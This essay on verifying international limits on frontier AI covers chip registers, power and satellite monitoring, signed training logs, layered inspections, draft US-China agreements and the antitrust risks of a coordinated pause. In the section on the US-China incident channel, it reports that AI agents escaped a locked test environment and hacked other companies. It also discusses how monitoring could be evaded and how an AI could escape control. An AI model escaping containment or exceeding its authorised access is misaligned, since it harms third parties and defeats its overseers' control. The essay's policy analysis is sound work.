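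Satellites cannot follow chips once they leave the factory. Tracking them would require owners to register each chip and its location, and inspectors to check samples, much as the IAEA checks declared uranium. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up a register within a year. Existing chips would be harder to register, because companies had sold millions by 2024 and nobody had kept a central record. But the world's stock is growing so quickly that a register of new chips alone would cover about 70 per cent of AI computing power after one year and 91 per cent after two.

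Outsiders can already find many of the buildings that house these chips. Epoch AI's researchers learn of data centres from company announcements, news reports and social media, then estimate their size from satellite images, building permits and company documents, according to the group's *Methodology*. At its launch, the group's database covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or 15 per cent of the AI chips delivered by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By July 2026 the sites it tracked represented about 12 million H100 equivalents, as Liang reports. On 18 November it was tracking 96 sites, 76 operating and 20 under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026).

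Most of the world's AI chips are at sites that Epoch AI does not list, but these sites are not necessarily secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest ones and does not try to list them all. A wider search is possible. *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a Harvard-led team used satellite images to identify 403 very large data centres in the United States alone. The team estimated that they used 82 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year, which works out at an average of 23 megawatts each. But the team's data ended in April 2025, 19 months before publication, and many of these sites do ordinary cloud computing.

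Outsiders also need other evidence to interpret satellite images. Images of Huawei's Horinger site show that developers demolished villages to make room for data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the campus can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment. They concluded that much of the campus was for AI partly because Huawei's own documents describe the servers there. A government that wanted to keep a site's purpose secret would not publish such documents.

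### How much power reveals

Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and 5,000 draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. The largest sites now far exceed 130 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI has found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The most ambitious projects are therefore becoming easier to see.

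Small sites are much less distinctive. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity in 2023, and that over 80 per cent of data centre electricity went to work other than AI. High power use at a site therefore does not show that it is training a model.

A training site's power use becomes a weaker sign of what its models can do as chips and algorithms grow more efficient. According to Scher and Thiergart, the computing that AI chips do per watt has increased about 1.6-fold a year, and better algorithms have added a further gain of roughly threefold a year. If both trends continued, a training run that needs 130 megawatts today would need 27 next year and less than 6 the year after. The leading developers would presumably use the same gains to train more capable models at their largest sites. Monitors could therefore follow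 the most capable models by watching only those sites, but to enforce a fixed limit on capability they would have to watch smaller and smaller ones.

Distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model, has a similar effect. Google has already trained a Gemini model this way. As distributed training becomes more efficient, the size of any one building puts less of a limit on what its owner can train. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards and supplementing this with searches for unknown data centres.

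### What the chips are doing

The same chips can train a model or serve a finished one to users, and an outsider needs the owner's help to find out which they are doing.

One approach is compute accounting. The owner records what the chips did, and inspectors check the record to see whether enough computing time is left unexplained for a forbidden training run. A training run the size of GPT-4's would use about 4.8 million H100 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 22 million chip-hours in three months, so its owner would have to account for at least 78 per cent of them to rule out such a run at that site. But if 100 similar sites each left 1 per cent unexplained, the total would be enough for more than four such runs. If training can be split across sites, inspectors have to add up the unexplained time at all of them.

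Another approach would limit what the chips can do. Chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group could still run a model, but the groups could not efficiently train a large one together. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections, but they would not need to see any code.

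Knowing that chips are only running existing models is less reassuring than it once was. Daley points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can gain new capabilities from more computing time without another training run.

Companies also keep some models for internal use, which outsiders cannot test. Monitoring the data centre could still reveal the training run, and an agreement could require the company to let inspectors test the model before the company uses it. Without one of these arrangements, other governments would have to rely on spies, leaks and the company's own statements.

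### Small experiments and ideas

New training methods usually start with small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Developers came up with about half of these innovations using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s use about as much electricity as nine American homes. Scher knows of no way to find every such group of chips in the world and calls them effectively undetectable.

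The larger tests that follow are easier to detect. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and some of the most important innovations have different effects at different scales. Researchers trying to advance the frontier therefore eventually need many more chips, much as the designers of the hydrogen bomb needed a test. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs at large monitored sites and look for undeclared methods. This would make the result of the original experiment harder to use, though it would not reveal the experiment itself.

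An untested idea leaves no physical trace, so governments would have to depend on people to report it. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Of the 28 methods Scher lists for verifying limits on research, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are the most promising against secret projects. One model is the programme of an American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also guesses that outlawing frontier research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

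These methods will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research. A project with fewer human researchers has fewer people who might report it, and the remaining evidence would be in the chips that run the AI systems.

### Proving one fact without revealing the model

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a training run stayed within an agreed limit but does not want to show anyone the model. It could save copies of the model at regular intervals during training and compute a hash of each one. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Any change to the model would almost certainly produce a different hash, but nobody could use the hash to reconstruct the model. The hashes would go into a log, and the chips would sign each entry with a private key, a secret number stored in the hardware, to show which chip made it.

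Inspectors would receive the log and later choose a few intervals at random. For each interval, the developer would load the saved copy of the model, the code and the training data into a small data centre that both sides had examined. Computers there would repeat that part of the training and check the result against the next entry in the log. Inspectors would learn only whether it matched. If 5 per cent of the entries were false, checking 60 entries at random would give inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry.

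This procedure can show that a log is accurate, but it gives no information about chips missing from it. It also depends on the private keys staying secret, since anyone who extracted one could forge entries. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips would be safe from the most capable governments. The two sides would also have to trust the shared data centre, and chips do not always produce exactly the same result when they repeat a computation.

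A simpler version, confidential computing, is already in use. A chip runs approved code in a protected area where neither side can see the other's data. Lawfare describes a pilot by OpenMined, a non-profit, with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and argues that companies and public bodies could use the approach at scale today. But all three participants wanted the pilot to work, so it is weak evidence of how the technology would perform against a government trying to cheat.

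### How ready the methods are

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine such tools with older ones. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check both that the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses. The times in the table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates for similar measures, counted from the start of a serious effort.

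| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | Governments may distrust the manufacturer, and may have to replace existing chips | 2–5 years |
| Network taps | Separate devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips | 1–5 years, depending on the design |
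| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show whether the declared work adds up to the total | Inspectors also need a trusted data centre to check the work | 1–3 years for the sensors |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Accomplices may be few and loyal | Less than a year |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully | Less than a year |
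| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Less than a year |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that determined governments could get around the first three layers of verification until much more research and testing is done. The layers that are ready now depend on people, and nobody knows how well they would work. All six layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they do not address small experiments.

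*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly concludes that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They would have to install special-purpose verification equipment in data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides had checked. The report judges that governments cannot detect AI emergencies from computing activity today but might be able to after five years. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify then. Agreements to pool resources for a common goal can already be verified.

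This forecast is more convincing because Harack and colleagues assume difficult conditions. They suppose that distributed training will lose little efficiency, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that governments will have to verify secret military and intelligence uses of AI without exposing them. However, the five years begin only when governments start the work. If the cost of matching a given model fell threefold a year, it would fall more than 200-fold over those five years, before the equipment was ready.

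Export controls could allow some checks sooner, because a seller can make them a condition of sale. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that could be in place in about a year for checking where chips are, who is using them and whether the use is prohibited. They suggest that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

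Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, discusses how the two countries could turn general goals into specific claims that each could check. It distinguishes verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspectors would presumably belong to the first group, signed logs to the second and devices in data centres to the third. The paper describes some methods as more mature than others and calls for joint research and testing. This is a modest proposal, but governments are more likely to trust a tool that their own experts helped to design.

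Most current rules rely on developers to report on themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China have all introduced audits with self-reporting requirements, but argues that these do not replace outside verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI companies asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

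### Combining imperfect checks

Several weak checks can be fairly strong together. For example, if three independent checks each have a 40 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, so the chance that at least one detects it is about 78 per cent.

The three checks would detect less together if they shared a weakness. Suppose each check still detects 40 per cent of violations overall, but half of all violations involve something that defeats all three, such as a site that nobody knows about. Together they would detect just under 50 per cent, not much more than one check alone. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", and a whistleblower and a power meter fail for different reasons. But logs, network taps and sensors all work only at sites that inspectors can reach, so adding more of them would not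 help find a hidden site.

False alarms are also a problem. For example, a check with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about five false alarms in each round of inspections at 500 law-abiding sites, or 60 a year if inspectors used it monthly. If one more site was breaking the rules and the check had a 40 per cent chance of detecting it, only about one alarm in 13 would be real. If inspectors used three such checks and investigated every alarm, they would have about 15 false alarms to investigate each round.

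Inspectors could wait until at least two of the three checks raised an alarm at the same site. If the checks were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one in seven sweeps, but the chance of detecting a real violation would fall from 78 to 35 per cent. The parties would have to choose between more false alarms and more missed violations, as American and Soviet negotiators did when they argued over how many suspicious earthquakes to inspect.

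### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Baker judged in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than the ones governments had managed in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states already tell inspectors where their nuclear power plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker's rough calculations suggested that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. A lack of precedents had not prevented nuclear verification either. International inspectors covered only research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

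For Baker's judgement to hold, researchers would have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited verification system that they could expand quickly.

Daley doubts that better technology will make the secrecy problem easier. In Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, inspectors may see more than they were meant to. Daley adds that AI can infer secrets from information a state has agreed to share. A series of simple reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. A government also has to consider what a rival with better AI could learn from the same reports in ten years. It may therefore share less. The rival would then be less certain and ask for more access, so better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach.

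The problem has a nuclear precedent, since British scientists learned the key to hydrogen bomb design from the debris of a Soviet test. It is probably more serious for AI, because the reports would be frequent and analysts could combine them with many other sources. But Daley does not estimate how much the reports would reveal. He proposes designing each check so that the inspected country can confirm what information leaves the site, though he says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state. Baker's optimism also depends on this kind of protection, so he and Daley disagree mainly about whether engineers can provide it.

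Nuclear arms control is a better model for limits on computing power than for limits on what AI models can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, and that there is no comparable way to detect the harm an AI system might do. Inspectors can physically measure chips and electricity, so a limit on computing power resembles a limit on missiles or uranium. There is not yet an equivalent way to measure what a model can do.

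Governments may also have less time to learn from mistakes with AI than they had with nuclear weapons. Early nuclear inspections missed secret sites such as Iraq's, but Baker notes that other governments discovered those programmes, or the countries running them gave them up, before they produced a weapon. Daley warns that if monitors detect a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they are too late to warn anyone.

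Baker therefore wants governments, companies and independent scientists to start testing the methods in short cycles before negotiators commit to fixed positions. The international group of scientists that developed monitoring for the nuclear test ban took two decades. A limited system like the one Baker proposed would also help, because governments could find out what the checks miss and what sensitive information they reveal while a mistake would still do little harm.

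## Proposed limits on frontier AI and who would have to agree

No international agreement limits the development of frontier AI, but researchers have proposed several ways to limit it. Some plans need only one government to start, and others eventually need nearly every government to take part.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the United States could first limit its own companies and later try to turn the rules into an international agreement. They define pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or everywhere, produce AI above a chosen level of capability. They argue that American limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. The limits would slow China only while its developers depended on American progress, and would not stop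 them from closing the gap.

### A draft agreement led by two states

The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could change the rules quickly while it was small and could admit other members later.

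| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |

The ban would begin at about a quarter of the computing DeepSeek used for its R1 model and a fifth of what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from 2025. Developers could keep running existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

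Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. At 30 per cent of full speed, they would take about 12 days to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and more than three years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore easily evade the approval rule but would have trouble breaking the ban.

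Better algorithms would weaken this protection. If they became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would fall below the ban's threshold in just over two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold. Their draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The research ban would be the hardest part of the agreement for outsiders to monitor.

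States that joined the coalition could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a state outside the coalition pursued superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting the project. The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants shows a danger of such escalation, since it left inspectors knowing less about Iran's uranium than before.

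Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would give up the American lead in AI and some benefits, and would risk exposing secrets. It would also leave the world's AI chips in place, so a government that quit could start a large training run quickly. Dismantling the chips and their factories might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but would make the agreement much harder to accept. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages, because neither government wanted a halt when the paper was written.

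### Chips as a reward and a threat

In 2025 the AI policy researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The governments that control the chip supply chain, mainly the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, could start it among themselves, and other countries could join one at a time to get chips.

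This plan needs little initial consent, but it is better suited to stopping new developers than to restraining the leaders. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project. The threat of losing imports would weaken as China learned to make its own chips, just as nuclear export controls weakened once countries could build centrifuges.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten "throttling" to win a deal that binds both countries. Chips are the obvious thing to throttle. But the threat works only if China believes that the pressure will end when it complies and that the deal itself will not keep it behind.

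The United States has not yet made China a clear offer. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between using technology controls as a bargaining tool and enforcing them strictly, but considers a middle path more likely. That path may combine the drawbacks of both, because leaky controls put less pressure on China, and China has less reason to negotiate if the controls might stay in place whatever it does.

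### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but cooperation on the worst risks was possible.

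The US and Chinese governments agreed to something narrower still, a regular dialogue on what they called "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

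In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. Because the definition is missing, it is unclear whether the United States would now have to tell China about a similar event. By contrast, the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents specified events that each had to report at once, including any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war.

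Neither Xi's visit to Washington nor the November summit in Shenzhen produced a limit on AI for the United States and China to verify. Even the incident channel depends on each government choosing to report its own failures, and neither can check whether the other has done so.

### Developers who want to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that are "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement explains that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

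An early count gave 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. By mid-September there were nearly 1,400, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). It was unusual for so many people building a technology to ask for a way to restrain it, but they signed as individuals, which bound no company, and they asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown itself.

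*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match it, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

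The first step needs no agreement between companies, but the second does, and nobody has settled what it would require. Leicht and Singer list possible measures of pace, such as the capability of a company's models or the share of its computing power that goes to developing new ones. These could give different results, since a company that used all its chips for research would be fast by the second measure even if its models had barely improved. In November, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew what pacing meant in practice. A limit on speed is harder to monitor than a ban because inspectors must measure how much development is happening, not just whether there is any.

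The White House chose voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such measures may reduce accidents, but the accord did not slow the companies that signed it.

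### The antitrust problem

American companies that agreed to slow down together could be breaking the law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to restrict output without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks like such an agreement, because competitors would be promising not to develop or sell products.

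Safety might not be a defence even if a court did weigh the benefits. An association of American engineers once argued that it should be allowed to ban competitive bidding because the practice would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat a risk of catastrophe differently, but a company that relied on that possibility could face years of litigation and damages of three times its customers' losses.

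The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. If each company decides for itself to pause when a model fails a safety test, the risk is small. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses at all of them, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement but still resembles one. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk. Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, would also prove that an agreement existed.

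Market concentration makes the dilemma worse. In the laboratory, four firms that could talk to each other kept prices much higher than eight did, and a handful of AI developers could probably coordinate more easily than a large industry. But when a few companies make nearly all the best models, a pause leaves customers with few alternatives. Regulators and courts have more reason to suspect an agreement that covers most of a market than one among minor competitors. An agreement small enough to avoid their suspicion would probably not slow frontier development.

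Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Both statements soon appeared in a lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI, and based their case on the companies' public statements. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Companies may lawfully reach the same decision independently, so the case depends largely on whether the executives were agreeing with one another or only expressing the same opinion. The suit could still discourage other companies from publicly matching a rival's promise.

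Opponents of an antitrust exemption fear that companies would use safety as cover for ordinary collusion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked its contributors whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation, which would make an exemption unnecessary. Felstead also rejects a general exemption and thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies obeying such a law would not be conspiring, and it would also bind any developer that refused to join a voluntary pause.

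By November Amodei was also proposing legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) calls for risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and rules on the overall pace of AI development. An American law would settle the antitrust question in the United States, but it would not cover Chinese developers.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

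Even if their companies wanted to slow down, governments might have less reason to agree to limit AI than they had to limit nuclear weapons. The country in the lead may expect a lasting advantage, the two sides may never be equal, the civilian benefits are larger, and experts disagree about the danger.

A simple calculation shows how the first two objections depend on the last. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to either country and losing is worth nothing. The leader thinks its chance of winning is p, the follower thinks its own chance is r, and both think that a race has a probability q of ending in a disaster that leaves neither with anything. Racing is then worth 100p(1 − q) to the leader and 100r(1 − q) to the follower. If an agreement removes the danger and preserves the full 100 for them to divide, some division can satisfy both when

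(p + r)(1 − q) ≤ 1.

| Estimated chances of winning | Value of a disaster to each side | Risk needed for any deal | Risk needed for an equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | Almost none | 37.5% |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 17% | 37.5% |
| 80% and 40% | −100 | 6% | 17% |

In the second and third rows, the chances add up to more than 100 per cent because both sides are overconfident, as General Groves was about the Soviet bomb. The table also shows why a leader might accept an unequal agreement but refuse an equal one.

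Some American advocates of pacing reply that the United States can slow down without losing its advantage. Parrack argues that its real lead is in computing power, and that as AI improves, more chips will increasingly mean more AIs doing research and other work. That argument may alarm Chinese leaders even if it reassures American ones. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping export controls, and Chinese leaders could likewise see this as a request to slow down without a chance of catching up.

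A ban on new training would formally treat the United States and China equally. China could train models up to the same limit, which would eliminate the American lead in new models, but the United States would still have far more computing power for running them. Nuclear negotiators could count each side's missiles and set equal limits, whereas AI negotiators would also have to decide how many chips make up for a weaker model.

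A long halt would sacrifice large civilian benefits. Suppose the two sides agree on their chances of winning, so that p + r = 1, and a disaster has a value of zero. If a halt of several decades gave up half the value of AI, it would be worthwhile only if the risk of disaster exceeded 50 per cent. A slowdown that gave up 5 per cent would be worthwhile if the risk exceeded 5 per cent, provided it removed the danger. This helps explain why Amodei, who thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, rejects a halt. Scher and colleagues doubt that a few years would be enough, and consider extinction far worse than losing a race.

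The size of the risk is therefore crucial, but disputed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". Other critics think Amodei is too optimistic. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone is careful.

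Fear of losing control could still give rivals a common interest. A nuclear weapon mainly threatens its owner's enemies, but an AI system that escaped its developers' control could also harm the country that built it. If leaders believed this, winning the race would look less attractive, and they could agree to limits without trusting each other's intentions. Singer expects that China may change its position if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. However, a model that provides convincing evidence of that risk may already be dangerous.

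Agreements between governments to warn each other of incidents avoid much of this problem. They do not require equal capabilities, they sacrifice few civilian benefits, and they can be useful to governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is. They could also reduce that disagreement by giving both sides some of the same evidence. But a government may hide an embarrassing failure, as the Soviet government hid its biological weapons programme, and a warning does not by itself stop anyone from building the next model.

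### How long two states would be enough

| Who must act first | Plan | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| One government | American limits on American companies | Chinese developers might catch up in about six months |
| Two governments | Scher and colleagues' draft | The next developer might catch up in a couple of years |
| About four governments | Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | China may be able to make enough of its own chips around 2030 |
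| Three to five companies | An agreement among American developers | It may be illegal, and Chinese developers are outside it |

The first two times are Scher and colleagues' rough estimates of how soon other developers would reach the current frontier, and they do not know how much longer superintelligence would take. The United States and China are still the right place to start because they have most of the world's AI compute. The rest is more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but it is spread across many countries, and American companies own some of it.

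An agreement between only the United States and China would be enough for much longer if it limited research as well as chips. Suppose the best outside developer has only a tenth of the computing needed to pass the frontier, and export controls prevent it from buying more chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it will catch up in about two years. If limits on research in the two countries slow that improvement to 1.3-fold a year, it will need almost nine. An agreement on chips alone would therefore give the two governments little time to bring in everyone else.

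Other countries would have different reasons to join. Those without advanced AI might want chips and access to existing models, while the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea might ask for a say in the rules in return for controlling exports. Trade restrictions could make staying out more expensive as membership grew, as they did under the agreement on ozone-depleting chemicals. But if the two leading countries kept the best models for themselves, other governments might conclude that joining would keep them permanently behind. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse a bargain of that kind.
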